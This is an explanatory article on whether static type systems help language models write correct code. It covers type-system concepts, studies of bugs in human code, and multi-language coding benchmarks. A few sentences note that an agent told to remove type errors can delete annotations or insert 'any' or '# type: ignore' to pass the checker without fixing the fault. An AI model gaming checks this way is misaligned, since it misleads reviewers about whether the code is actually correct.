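# Do strong static type systems make language models write more correct code?

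## Type systems, type checkers and code-writing models

A static type system is a set of rules about what kinds of values each part of a program may handle. A type checker applies these rules before the program runs. Programmers disagree about whether the rules help when a language model writes the code. Some think types catch a model's mistakes early and with little effort, while others think they add work and catch little that tests would miss.

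Programmers argued about the benefits of static types long before language models wrote code. Dan Luu's *Literature review on the benefits of static types* found that most experiments on human programmers showed very small effects, if any. Popular opinion now leans towards types anyway. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) calls them a safety net for code you didn't write yourself, though Microsoft owns both GitHub and TypeScript, a typed language. Ronacher's *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) was less sure. Ronacher, who says he is a fan of Rust and TypeScript, saw some benefit in types for coding agents, and in his experience agents perform well when they write TypeScript. He did not know whether they do better in it than in plain JavaScript, but the types did not seem to do any harm.

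### One function in two languages

Suppose a shop needs a function that takes a percentage off a price. In Python, a dynamic language (one that checks the kinds of values only while the program runs), a first attempt might look like this:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - percent / 100
```

TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, and there the same function carries a note of what goes in and what comes out:

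```typescript
function discounted(price: number, percent: number): number {
  return price - percent / 100;
}
```

Suppose another part of the program takes the price from a web form as text and calls `discounted("80", 25)`. This is a type error, meaning that the program applies an operation, here subtraction, to a kind of value the operation cannot properly handle. Python reports nothing until it reaches the subtraction, then stops with a `TypeError`. If no test runs the branch containing the call, a customer may be the first to see the error. TypeScript's checker reports the error at the call before the program runs: "Argument of type 'string' is not assignable to parameter of type 'number'". Plain JavaScript reports no error, because it converts the text "80" to the number 80 and continues.

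The function has another fault. A quarter off 80 is 60, but `discounted(80, 25)` returns 79.75, because the formula subtracts a quarter of one unit instead of a quarter of the price. Neither language reports this, because the function takes numbers and returns a number, as its types require. Finding the mistake takes a test or a reader who knows what a discount is. GitHub cites a finding that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type-check failures, and invites readers to imagine 94% of their failures gone. But that figure is a share of compilation errors, and the discount function compiles, so its fault would not be counted.

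Python programmers can also get the error reported early. They annotate the function (`price: float`) and run a separate checker such as mypy, which flags the call. Python itself does not enforce the annotations, which Loyola University Chicago's *Type Hints for Functions* describes as purely informational.

### What "strong static typing" runs together

People who recommend "strong static typing" for models usually mean several properties at once, and a language can have one without the others.

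A type system is static or dynamic depending on when it checks types. Dynamically typed languages still have types. In Python, for example, every value has a type while the program runs, and Python's *Type system concepts* describes how the language checks that type before operations such as arithmetic.

*Strong* and *weak* have no settled meaning. The Java specification, in Oracle's *Types, Values, and Variables*, calls Java strongly typed because types limit the values that a variable can hold or an expression can produce. Most programmers use the terms more loosely, to describe how readily a language automatically converts one kind of value into another. By that measure, Python is dynamic and fairly strong, C is static and fairly weak, and JavaScript is dynamic and very weak. In an example from TypeScript's introduction for new programmers, dividing 4 by an empty list in JavaScript produces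 "Infinity".

A type system is *sound* if it ensures what its designers intended it to ensure, according to the informal definition in Tate's *Java is Unsound*. Usually that means a variable meant for numbers never holds anything else. TypeScript is deliberately *unsound*, which TypeScript's *Soundness* attributes to the goal of supporting all JavaScript code. In an example from *Soundness*, the line `const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number` passes the checker but leaves text in a variable of type number. Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues (2014), in *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript*, built a sound mode for the language, with stricter rules and some checks left in the running program.

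Java's designers aimed for soundness and added run-time checks where they knowingly left gaps. For instance, Java lets a program treat an array of strings as an array of general objects, but throws an exception if the program tries to store a number in it. In *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, Amin and Tate (2016) reported an unplanned gap, found twelve years after the features behind it were released. Their short program contains no explicit conversion and satisfies the Java specification, yet it assigns an integer to a string variable. It does this using null, the empty value that Java accepts in place of any object. Even then, the Java virtual machine stops the program with an exception. TypeScript has no such run-time checks, because its compiler erases the types before the code runs.

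Types can be *annotated* by the programmer or *inferred* by the compiler. Java requires annotations on most declarations, while OCaml and Haskell compilers can infer nearly all types from how the code uses its values. Go and Rust require types on function signatures but infer them inside the body. TypeScript also narrows types based on the program's branches, and its inference is broader than that of Go, Rust or Java, according to Loyola Marymount University's course notes. Annotations add to the output a model has to generate, but it gets no information from inferred types that aren't written in the code.

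*Gradual or complete* refers to how much of the program the rules cover. Gradual typing adds optional static types to a dynamic language, so that checked and unchecked code can mix. TypeScript and Python with mypy both work this way. Both have a special type for values the checker has no type information about, `any` in TypeScript and `Any` in Python, and the checker allows practically every operation on such values. According to mypy's *Dynamically typed code*, values derived from an `Any` value usually become `Any` as well, and libraries without types are a major source of `Any` values. Mypy also doesn't check functions without annotations by default. In an example from mypy's *Getting started*, such a function joins "Hello " to a name, and mypy reports no error when the function is passed the number 123. Knowing that a project uses mypy therefore means little without knowing its type coverage,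 the share of the codebase that has types the checker can use.

One guideline of Python's type system, the gradual guarantee, is that removing annotations should not produce new type errors. This suits teams that add types gradually. It also means a model told to eliminate type errors can often do so by deleting annotations, unless the project's settings require them.

TypeScript's `strict` option makes the checker report variables that would otherwise default to `any`, and values that might be missing where the code assumes they are present. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) lists the option as on by default. It was off by default in the 5.x versions, so an experiment that ran one of those compilers with default settings tested a weaker checker than programmers now get by default.

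`Any` is an escape hatch, a language feature that switches off checking for a piece of code. Another is the `# type: ignore` comment, for which mypy's *Type inference and type annotations* recommends adding a reason. Complete type systems have escape hatches too. Rust has `unsafe` blocks for operations that the compiler cannot prove safe, and Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Go's `any` has the same name as TypeScript's but is not an escape hatch, since the programmer must check what the value is before using it as, say, a number.

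| Language | When the check happens | Silent conversion | Soundness | Annotations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python with mypy | Separate tool before the run; Python itself during it | Little | Unsound, through `Any` | Optional | Gradual |
| TypeScript | Before the run only | Checker forbids much that JavaScript allows | Unsound by design | Mostly on parameters | Gradual |
| Java | Before, with some checks during the run | Some, such as whole numbers to fractions | Known gaps, which run-time checks cover | On most declarations | Complete |
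| Go | Before, with some checks during the run | None between number types | Sound by design, apart from `unsafe` and data races | On signatures | Complete |
| Rust | Before | Very little | Sound by design outside `unsafe`; a few compiler bugs | On signatures | Complete |
| OCaml | Before | None between number types | Sound by design, apart from hatches | Rarely necessary | Complete |
| Haskell | Before | None between number types | Sound by design, apart from hatches | Rarely necessary, customary on top-level functions | Complete |
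| Lean | Before | Only conversions that a library declares | Sound by design; a small kernel rechecks proofs | On most definitions | Complete |

Lean is the odd one out, since its types can mention values and so state what a program is supposed to compute.

Rust also has ownership rules, which none of the scales captures. Every value in a Rust program has exactly one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Assigning a value to another variable or passing it to a function moves it there, and the old name becomes unusable (Rust copies simple values such as numbers instead). Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without taking ownership. At any moment, a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it, and no reference may outlive the value. A part of the compiler, the borrow checker, enforces these rules. If a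 program passes a list to a function that takes ownership and then tries to print the list, it does not compile, whereas the same steps are legal in Python. The rules prevent safe Rust code from using freed memory and from having data races, where two threads access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes. The borrow checker also rejects some programs that would have run correctly, and a model then has to restructure the code so that it compiles.

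### How a model writes code

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and the software around it picks one, appends it and repeats. This procedure does not involve a type checker. The model's knowledge of a type system comes from its training, which puts it at a disadvantage in low-resource languages, those with little code in the training data.

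In the simplest kind of test, the model reads a problem and writes a program, with no chance to revise it. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's single attempt passes all the tests. To reduce the effect of luck, researchers often draw *n* attempts at each problem, count the *c* that pass, and average *c*/*n* over the problems. A program that does not compile scores zero, as does one that gives a wrong answer. Rejecting programs at compile time therefore cannot by itself raise pass@1, because the rejected programs would have failed anyway or, occasionally, would have passed. If a typed language scores higher on this measure, the advantage must arise before or while the model writes the program.

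A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs tools in a loop until it judges the task done. Agents are usually scored by solve rate, the share of tasks for which their code passes hidden tests. The tests are hidden so that the agent cannot write code just to fit them. An agent can fix a type error and still solve the task, but the fix takes another round of reading and rewriting, so token use matters as well as solve rate. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, ran five recent models on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, controlled for difficulty, and found stark and consistent differences in the number of tokens used. One reason was that agents working in unfamiliar languages kept producing code that did not compile.

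### Four points at which types can act

A code-writing system can use types to give the model context, to restrict what it generates, to produce error messages it can use to repair its code, and to reject code that fails type checking.

Types in a model's context give it information even when no checker runs. The signature of `discounted` shows that both arguments are numbers, but not whether a quarter should be written as 25 or 0.25. How much type information an agent gets depends on its tools. According to Ronacher, most agents in August 2025 had no access to a language server, the program that gives an editor the type of whatever is under the cursor. An agent without one has to rely on the types in the files it opens.

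Type-constrained decoding rejects tokens that cannot lead to a well-typed program. To do this, the decoder has to check what the unfinished code could still become. In the faulty call discussed earlier, it cannot reject a quotation mark after `discounted(`, because the argument could still become `"80".length`, which is a number and therefore valid. Once the model has written `"80"`, however, the decoder can reject a comma, since that would fix the argument as a string.

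Error messages help most when they include the fix. If a calculation misspells `obj.height` as `obj.heigth`, JavaScript uses the missing value and returns "NaN" (not a number), while TypeScript reports the missing property and adds "Did you mean 'height'?". A developer's account on marclove.pages.dev (2025) says that agents did not write better Rust on the first try, and that Rust's advantage came from compiler errors that explained what had gone wrong and how to fix it. *Talk*, from the makers of the Python type checker Pyrefly, presents the theory that a checker lets an agent catch errors sooner and confirm each fix as it goes, with fewer slow test runs. That argument depends partly on speed, and Microsoft reports that TypeScript 7 cut a full build of the code editor VS Code from 125.7 seconds to 10.6. *The Compiler Is the Cheapest Eval You'll Ever Run* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that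 Rust imposes the richest constraints but builds slowly, while Go builds fast but checks less each time.

Whether a type error stops code from running depends on the toolchain. Java code that fails the type check does not normally become a running program. TypeScript's compiler reports type errors but still outputs runnable JavaScript unless the programmer sets an option that forbids it, according to TypeScript's *The Basics*. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, does not check types at all. It replaces the types in a TypeScript file with blank space and executes the rest, according to Node.js' *Modules* documentation. In Python and TypeScript, type errors therefore block code only where a team enforces the check, for instance with a rule that no change enters the shared codebase while the checker reports an error. An agent that is allowed to write `any` or `# type: ignore`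 can satisfy such a rule without fixing the fault.

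## What a type checker can catch in principle, and what it caught in human code

A specification describes what a program is supposed to do, so that someone can judge the program against it. A type is a partial specification, so a wrong program can still fit it. The faulty discount formula, for example, fits its type, as the correct one would. A type checker can therefore catch more errors when fewer wrong programs fit the type.

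### How much a type rules out

Some types restrict a function to a few kinds of behavior. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, considers a function that takes a list, returns a list of the same type, and must work for every element type. Programmers call such a function generic, and in TypeScript its signature would be `function f<X>(items: X[]): X[]`. Because X could be any type, the function has no operations to apply to the elements, such as adding or comparing them, and it cannot make new ones. It can only rearrange, drop or repeat the elements it was given.

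From this type alone, Wadler derives a theorem. Take any function *a* that converts one kind of element into another, and write map(*a*, *items*) for the list that results from applying *a* to every element. Then:

map(*a*, *f*(*items*)) = *f*(map(*a*, *items*))

Rearranging a list and converting its elements can be done in either order with the same result. For example, adding one to each element of [1, 2, 3] and reversing the list gives [4, 3, 2] whichever step comes first. The order does matter for a function that removes odd numbers. Removing them from [1, 2, 3] and then adding one gives [3], but adding one first gives [2, 3, 4], which becomes [2, 4] once the odd number is removed. Such a function has to inspect the numbers, so it fits the type "list of integers to list of integers" but not the generic type.

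The theorem makes it possible to count the behaviours that *f*'s type still allows. Any three-element list can be made from [0, 1, 2] by replacing each number with the element at that position, so the result of *f* on [0, 1, 2] determines its result on every three-element list. If that result also has three elements, *f* has only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible behaviours on such lists. A function on lists of 32-bit integers could return any of 2^96 three-element lists for each input.

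The type still allows 27 possibilities, so it doesn't determine what the function does. Reversing the list, leaving it alone and repeating its first element three times all fit. The theorem also depends on the language. Wadler proves it for a small formal language, and it needs an extra condition once the language allows unrestricted recursion. It can fail in TypeScript, where a generic function can use `typeof` to check whether an element is a number and treat numbers differently.

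A function that sorts integers has a loose type, "list of integers to list of integers". A correct sort returns the same elements it received, each as many times as before, in ascending order. The type requires neither the same elements nor the order, so a checker would accept a function that returns an empty list, the input unchanged, the list in descending order, or [1, 2, 3] every time. Making the sort generic helps a little. A generic sort takes a comparison function along with the list and can only return elements from that list, so the version that always returns [1, 2, 3] fails the check. But Wadler points out that a function for removing adjacent duplicates has the same generic type as a sort. A type can require both the right elements and the right order only if it can refer to values, as dependent types can.

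### The limit on the direct gain

Suppose a checker finds every ill-typed program in a batch, and the model repairs each one until it passes the check. Let *t* be the share of all programs that were ill-typed, and *r* the chance that a repaired program is correct. If every ill-typed program counted as a failure before, the share of correct programs rises by:

gain = *t* × *r*

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, the gain cannot exceed *t*. The repairs do not change well-typed programs, so incorrect ones stay incorrect. In Python and TypeScript, where code with type errors can still run, some ill-typed programs may have been correct before the repair. If *q* is their share of the ill-typed programs, the gain shrinks to *t* × (*r* − *q*), which is negative if the repairs break more programs than they fix.

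In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 programs pass their tests, 100 fail the type check, and 300 pass the type check but fail their tests. The model then repairs all 100 type errors.

| Chance that a repaired program is correct | Correct programs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 |
| 1 in 5 | 620 | 380 |
| 2 in 3 | 667 | 333 |
| Certain | 700 | 300 |

Of the 900 programs that were well-typed from the start, 600 succeeded, or two in three. Programs whose type errors have been repaired could easily do worse. Type errors probably cluster in hard problems, and a model that is wrong about what a library function returns may also be wrong about what it does. On the other hand, some type errors are slips in otherwise correct programs, such as a missing conversion from text to number, and repairing them makes the program correct.

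GitHub's figure, that 94% of compilation errors were type errors, does not give *t* or *r*. The percentage could be the same for a model whose code failed to compile only once in a thousand attempts, and removing all of that model's type errors would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Types can also help in ways the formula leaves out. When given as context, they can improve programs that never had a type error. For example, a signature showing that a lookup may return nothing can prompt the model to handle that case, which would move a program from the 300 to the 600. An error message that points to the right line may help an agent find a logical fault in the same place, or leave it more attempts to fix failing tests. So if adding types raises the share of correct programs by more than *t*, something besides the removal of type errors must account for part of the increase.

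The formula also omits the drawbacks of type checking. Annotations and error messages use tokens, and the errors can distract the model from the task. For instance, the model might break working code by restructuring it to satisfy the checker.

### The shift hypothesis

According to the pessimistic view, the shift hypothesis, *r* is close to zero. Removing type errors would barely change the total number of failures, because nearly all the same programs would then fail their tests. In the example, nearly all of the 100 ill-typed programs would join the 300 that fail their tests, and the share of correct programs would stay near 60%.

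An experimenter can test this by running the same model on the same problems with and without removing type errors, and sorting the programs into correct ones, type errors and test failures. If the hypothesis holds, test failures rise by almost as much as type errors fall. If *r* is two thirds, test failures rise by only a third as much.

The total number of failures can mislead, because a method that repairs some programs and damages others may leave the total unchanged. It is better to track each ill-typed program and count how many become correct. A fair baseline is the success rate of well-typed programs on the same problems, since an average over all problems would include the easy ones, where type errors are probably rare. Type-constrained decoding suits this test because an experimenter can switch it on and off for the same model.

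### Bugs that types would have caught

Well before models wrote much code, Gao, Bird and Barr estimated how many bugs in human code a type checker could catch, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017). They drew 400 fixed bugs at random from public JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added type annotations around the lines the fix had changed, and ran two checkers, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript 2.0 (Bird worked at Microsoft). They aimed for annotations that the correct program would also satisfy, because a wrong annotation can trigger an error unrelated to the bug. Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 18.5%. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (2026) still cites the figure.

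Gao and colleagues attributed 78% of the bugs that neither checker caught to errors in implementing the specification, such as a wrong condition or a missing case. The fault in the discount formula is an error of this kind. The second-largest single category was text with the wrong content, such as a wrong web address, which is still a valid string. A stricter checker also caught more bugs. TypeScript 2.0 had just introduced an option that reports values that might be missing, and 22 of the 60 bugs it caught were ones that the previous version could not detect.

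Gao and colleagues consider 15% an underestimate, because public bugs have usually survived testing and review, while developers fix many type errors before anyone else sees the code. A model's first draft resembles that unseen code, so type errors may make up a larger share of its faults. But 15% could also be too high, because the researchers knew where each bug was and developers don't. On average, the researchers needed only 2.4 tokens of annotation per bug in TypeScript and 1.7 in Flow, not counting annotations for the rest of the program.

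Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, repeated the exercise with mypy on 210 Python projects. Mypy could have prevented 11% of all defects, a count that includes requests for changes, and 15% of the defects in which the code did not work as intended. The most common defects it caught involved None, Python's empty value. In one project, a database lookup returned None when it found no match, and the next function treated the result as a dictionary. The study found no significant difference in experience between developers who committed type-related defects and those who committed other defects.

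Other estimates for Python depend on how much of the code has annotations. In *The Power of Types* (2024), a checker detected 4.95% of real bugs in code without added annotations, and the estimate rose to about 15% for the checker pytype and 18% for mypy once the programs had them. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) cites an experiment in which three checkers caught 35% of bugs without added annotations, but the experiment covered only 40 bugs. Farrer found 17 bugs in about 7,600 lines by translating four Python programs into Haskell, according to the *Literature review on the benefits of static types*. If the code had a typical 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines, those 17 would be between 4% and 15% of the total.

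Checkers also miss many real type errors. In *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*, Oh and Oh (2024) collected 68 such errors from 20 open-source projects. Existing tools together found 16, and a tool Oh and Oh designed after studying these errors found 34. So in a dynamic language with a separate checker, *t* has to mean the share of programs the checker rejects, which can be much smaller than the share that contain a type error.

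### Experiments with programmers

In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) timed programmers on small tasks in Java and Groovy. This tests whether types help people get their work done, which a count of preventable bugs does not show. Groovy is a dynamic language close enough to Java that the researchers could use it as Java without type declarations. Each participant worked in both languages, and timing stopped when the program passed all its tests.

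Participants were faster with static types when using unfamiliar, undocumented classes and when fixing type errors. The researchers found no significant difference in speed when participants fixed semantic errors, where the types are right but the program does the wrong thing. Participants without static types also tended to look at different files more often, which may account for some of the extra time.

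The *Literature review on the benefits of static types* points out that the tasks were artificial. The code had no comments, the variable names did not indicate their types, and the researchers avoided loops and recursion to keep solving times comparable. Even so, differences between programmers were larger than differences between languages in all but two tasks.

In 1998, Prechelt and Tichy isolated the effect of checking by asking 34 programmers to write two small programs, one in a version of C that checks the arguments of function calls and one in an older version that does not. Hanenberg and colleagues report that checking significantly shortened development time for one task but not for the other. The finished programs had fewer faulty function calls when the compiler checked arguments, but according to the *Literature review*, this result may be weak because the experiment tested many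 measures and only some showed a difference.

Another experiment, also covered in the *Literature review*, tested type names that no checker enforced. Its 20 participants worked faster with an unfamiliar library when its source code included type names, but a single wrong type name slowed them down measurably. The participants' situation resembles that of a model with types in its context, and the result suggests that misleading annotations can do harm where no checker verifies them.

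Fischer and colleagues compared TypeScript with JavaScript, each with and without code completion, and participants took less time in TypeScript, according to Khan and colleagues. It Will Never Work in Theory's *To Type or Not to Type* (2021) reports that better code completion does not appear to be the reason. Other editor features that depend on types could still explain some of the benefit.

Other experiments found no benefit. In 2010, Hanenberg had 49 students write a scanner, which splits text into symbols, and a parser, which works out their structure. The students used either a statically or a dynamically typed version of a language he had designed for the experiment, and spent an average of 27 hours on the two tasks. The dynamic group finished the scanner faster, and the two groups' parsers did not differ significantly in the number of tests passed. In a pilot study, Daly and colleagues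 watched four Ruby programmers use a checker with type inference and classified only 13.4% of its error messages as informative.

### Comparing projects on GitHub

Experiments of this kind are small, so other researchers studied the history of real projects. In *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2017) analysed 728 popular projects in 17 languages. They counted a commit (a recorded change to the code) as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They then estimated how the number of bug fixes varied with language, adjusting for each project's age, size, and number of developers and commits.

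Haskell, Scala, Clojure and Ruby had fewer bug fixes than average, while C, C++, Objective-C, PHP and Python had more. For a project that would have four bug-fixing commits in an average language, the model predicted 4.8 in C++ and 3.1 in Haskell. Language accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the model explained. The ranking does not match the split between static and dynamic typing, since Clojure and Ruby are dynamic, and C and C++ are static. Among functional languages, though, the static ones had somewhat fewer bug fixes than the dynamic ones.

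*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the data behind the original 2014 version of the study and found serious problems. Ten professional developers checked a sample of commits and found that 36% of those labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. For instance, the search had matched "fix" inside "infix". Of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript, only 16 contained any TypeScript, because files of translated text can have the same extension. The JavaScript figures included thousands of changes to V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is mostly written in C++, and the JavaScript changes were tests for faults in the C++ code.

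The original analysis also tested many languages at once without correcting for chance results. With 16 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 56%. After all corrections, Berger and colleagues found that only four of the original eleven associations were still statistically significant, and those were very small. One of the four languages was Clojure, which is dynamically typed and had fewer bug fixes than average.

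In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied that the critics had largely replicated their results and had corrected too strictly for multiple comparisons. They had already corrected the TypeScript data in their 2017 version. Berger and colleagues found that a milder correction for multiple comparisons removed the same language from the list, so the dispute over strictness matters little. Both sides accept that the effects are small, and Ray and colleagues agree that there may be none. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) describes a further reanalysis, which found that the effect of language varied considerably with context and that differences between individual projects were disproportionately large.

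Comparing JavaScript with TypeScript should be cleaner because the languages are so similar. *To Type or Not to Type* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) compared 299 JavaScript and 305 TypeScript applications on GitHub. The TypeScript code had about half as many code smells (patterns that suggest poor design) per line. But bug fixes made up a larger share of its commits, averaging 20.6% per project against 12.6% for JavaScript. TypeScript projects that made less use of `any` did not have a lower share of bug fixes.

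This result and the 15% that Gao and colleagues found can both be right, because Gao and colleagues changed only a program's types, whereas Bogner and Merkel compared different programs by different people. Their TypeScript projects were typically larger and much more popular, with a median of 738 stars on GitHub against 84, and their developers may have recorded bugs more thoroughly. If types prevented 15% of bugs and nothing else differed, the share of bug fixes would fall from 12.6% to about 11%. The gap between the two groups of projects was five times as large as that fall and in the opposite direction, so the other differences could easily outweigh an effect of that size.

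### Why comparisons of models face the same problems

Popularity affects both kinds of study. A popular project has more users to find and report its bugs, and a popular language gives a model more code to learn from. A model may therefore write better Python than Haskell even if Haskell's type system helps it.

Programmers also use different languages for different tasks. Ray and colleagues found more concurrency errors (faults in how simultaneous parts of a program interact) in some languages than in others, but the *Literature review* suggests that programmers may choose Erlang and Go when they need concurrency. A model's record will likewise look worse in Rust than in Python if people mostly ask it for low-level systems code in Rust and short scripts in Python.

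Ray and colleagues warned that their small effects might come from the kind of person who prefers functional, static languages rather than from the languages themselves. Models learn from the code such people publish, so if careful programmers favour Haskell, a model may write better Haskell for reasons unrelated to the type checker. Teams that enforce strict types in deployed projects may also write more thorough tests.

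The cleanest way to avoid these problems is to keep the language, task and model the same and change only the types or the checking. Models are easier to study this way than people. Someone who has solved a problem in Java remembers the solution when solving it again in Groovy, and researchers have to design their experiments around that. A model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times under each condition, with no memory of earlier attempts.

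## One-attempt tests of the same problems in many languages

Most published comparisons of how well models write code in statically and dynamically typed languages come from benchmarks that give a model similar problems in many languages and score its first attempt. The model is the same in each comparison, but the languages differ in much more than their type systems. Because only the first attempt is scored, types can raise the score only by improving the code the model first writes.

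### Moving a problem from one language to another

Benchmark authors usually start from Python. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, gives the model a function's name and arguments, a comment describing what the function should do and, in most cases, a few examples. The model writes the body, and hidden tests call the finished function. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) wrote 18 small compilers for *MultiPL-E*, each of which translates everything except the body into a different language.

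Types make the tests harder to translate. A Python function that returns either a number or nothing has the type `Optional[int]`, and a test can compare its result directly with 5. In Rust the expected value has to be written as `Some(5)`, so the compiler that translates the tests needs to know the type. For languages such as C++ and Rust, Cassano and colleagues left out up to five problems whose types have no equivalent there. They also adapted the wording of the comments, so that in Perl, for instance, a "dictionary" becomes a "hash" and "True" becomes 1.

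Other benchmarks test whole programs rather than functions, by checking what each program prints for a given input. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, give the example of a Python function `is_not_prime`, whose tests require False for 2 and True for 10. They had a language model rewrite the task as a program that reads an integer and prints "True" or "False". The same software can then check solutions in any language.

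A translated TypeScript prompt contains the types of the arguments and the result, which the JavaScript prompt lacks, while an input-output problem contains no signature in either language. The drawback of input-output problems is that the model has to know how each language reads text. R has three interfaces for input and output but only one portable way to read standard input, so a model can understand the problem and still fail to read the input correctly.

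### What MultiPL-E found in 2022

Cassano and colleagues tested three models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's Codex, and sampled 200 attempts at each problem. Codex solved 45.9% of the Python problems and did slightly better in JavaScript, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Its results in C++, Scala and TypeScript were also not reliably different from its Python results. The models generally did better in widely used languages, with exceptions such as Lua, which was Codex's ninth-best language despite making up only 0.2% of activity on GitHub.

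The problems were translated into other languages, half of them statically typed, and typing had no significant overall effect on Codex's scores. On HumanEval the *p*-value was 0.33, so a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time if typing had no effect. On a second set of Python problems, the *p*-value was 0.23.

Three follow-up experiments changed the use of types but not the language. Replacing every type in the TypeScript signatures with `any` lowered Codex's score by 2.5 points. Removing the type annotations from the Python prompts had no significant effect. Skipping the type check on the TypeScript programs also made no significant difference, so the checker had rejected few programs that would have passed the tests.

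Cassano and colleagues concluded that a model needs informative types in a language where types are standard, but that annotations do not guide models in general. This may be because a signature full of `any` looks unlike the good TypeScript in the model's training data. The effect of the types was about as large as that of some trivial changes to the prompt. Using multi-line comments raised the score in Racket by 1.9 points and lowered it in PHP by 3.1, and leaving function arguments unnamed in Perl lowered the score there by 8 points.

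### AutoCodeBench and the Elixir result

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison from the Chinese company Tencent, tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages. Claude Opus 4 did best in Elixir, a dynamically typed language, where it solved 80.3% of the problems. It solved 74.9% in C# and 72.5% in Kotlin, which are both statically typed, but only 40.3% in Python, which is dynamically typed like Elixir.

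Claude Opus 4 scores about the same in static and dynamic languages, averaging 52.5% over the ten static ones and 52.1% over the ten dynamic ones. Without Elixir, the dynamic average would be 49.0%, so a single language can change the gap from 0.4 to 3.5 points.

In Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, José Valim, who created Elixir, gives three reasons for the language's success, none of which involves static types. First, data in Elixir is immutable, so a function cannot change a value that another part of the program holds. It takes everything it needs as arguments and returns any changes in its result. A model can therefore understand the function without reading much of the surrounding code. Second, Elixir's documentation often contains examples that the test suite runs, which makes those in the training data likely to be correct. Third, Elixir has stayed on version 1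 since 2014, so old code and tutorials still work.

But the Elixir problems may have been easier, since they were different from the Python problems. Chou and colleagues had a language model turn code from GitHub into a self-contained solution and write test inputs. Running the solution on those inputs gave the expected outputs, and the model then wrote a matching problem description. The researchers used problems made this way for six languages, including Python. For the other 14, they translated problems they had not already used, and Elixir's were translated from Python.

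The researchers then removed easy problems by having a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each one ten times and discarding those it solved every time. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems. A model that writes poor Elixir will fail even on easy problems, so those problems stay in the benchmark. Chou and colleagues suggest this is probably why top models scored so much higher in low-resource languages than in popular ones.

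Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small model, solved 35.4% of the Elixir problems and 12.2% of the Python ones. It has presumably seen far more Python than Elixir, so it is hard to believe that it writes Elixir three times as well. Six people checked the quality of the problems, but only in the six languages that needed no translation, and judged 87.6% of those problems valid.

AutoCodeBench-Lite, a simplified version with 1,586 problems, leaves out problems that fewer than two models solved and those that most models solved. It includes only 61 of the 198 Elixir problems, although 97.5% of the 198 had been solved by at least one model. Claude Opus 4's average over all languages is higher on this version, at 64.5% against 52.4%, but its Elixir score falls to 65.6%, which puts Elixir ninth of 20. The drop is consistent with many of the original Elixir problems being easy, but does not prove it,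 because leaving out the problems that most models solve would also hide a real advantage of the language.

### Identical problems in twelve languages

In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by using the same problems in every language. They converted programming-contest problems to input-output form and tested 24 openly available models and settings in 12 languages. To limit the chance that the models had seen the answers, they based their main results on problems published between February and May 2025.

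Python had the highest average score, 48.2%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%. Scala came last, below 29%. Kusama, Nakashima and Tokumasu found in *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) that Python also does better than the average of all languages when agents write tests for real repository issues.

Ivanova and colleagues describe the results as weaker in statically typed or less common languages. The second description fits better, because Java and C++ are static and beat JavaScript, Ruby and PHP, which are dynamic. The scores of individual models, in percent, also point away from typing:

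| Language | Typing | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Dynamic | 71.1 | 74.0 | 64.4 |
| JavaScript | Dynamic | 70.5 | 67.0 | 10.8 |
| Ruby | Dynamic | 70.2 | 49.4 | 18.3 |
| PHP | Dynamic | 66.1 | 69.0 | 15.8 |
| C++ | Static | 72.3 | 75.8 | 44.2 |
| Java | Static | 70.4 | 73.9 | 40.8 |
| Kotlin | Static | 71.0 | 67.7 | 17.3 |
| Rust | Static | 70.5 | 47.7 | 2.8 |
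| TypeScript | Static | 70.3 | 62.5 | 10.5 |
| Go | Static | 69.9 | 56.7 | 11.5 |
| C# | Static | 57.3 | 66.5 | 29.9 |
| Scala | Static | 54.1 | 57.6 | 6.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B, which had the best average, scored between 69.9% and 72.3% in nine of the twelve languages, including Python, Ruby, Rust and Go. Rust did not lag behind, which suggests that a strict type checker is not a serious obstacle to a good model. Nemotron, which had no explicit training across languages, did very badly in almost every language except Python, and it did far worse in JavaScript, which is dynamically typed, than in Java, which is statically typed.

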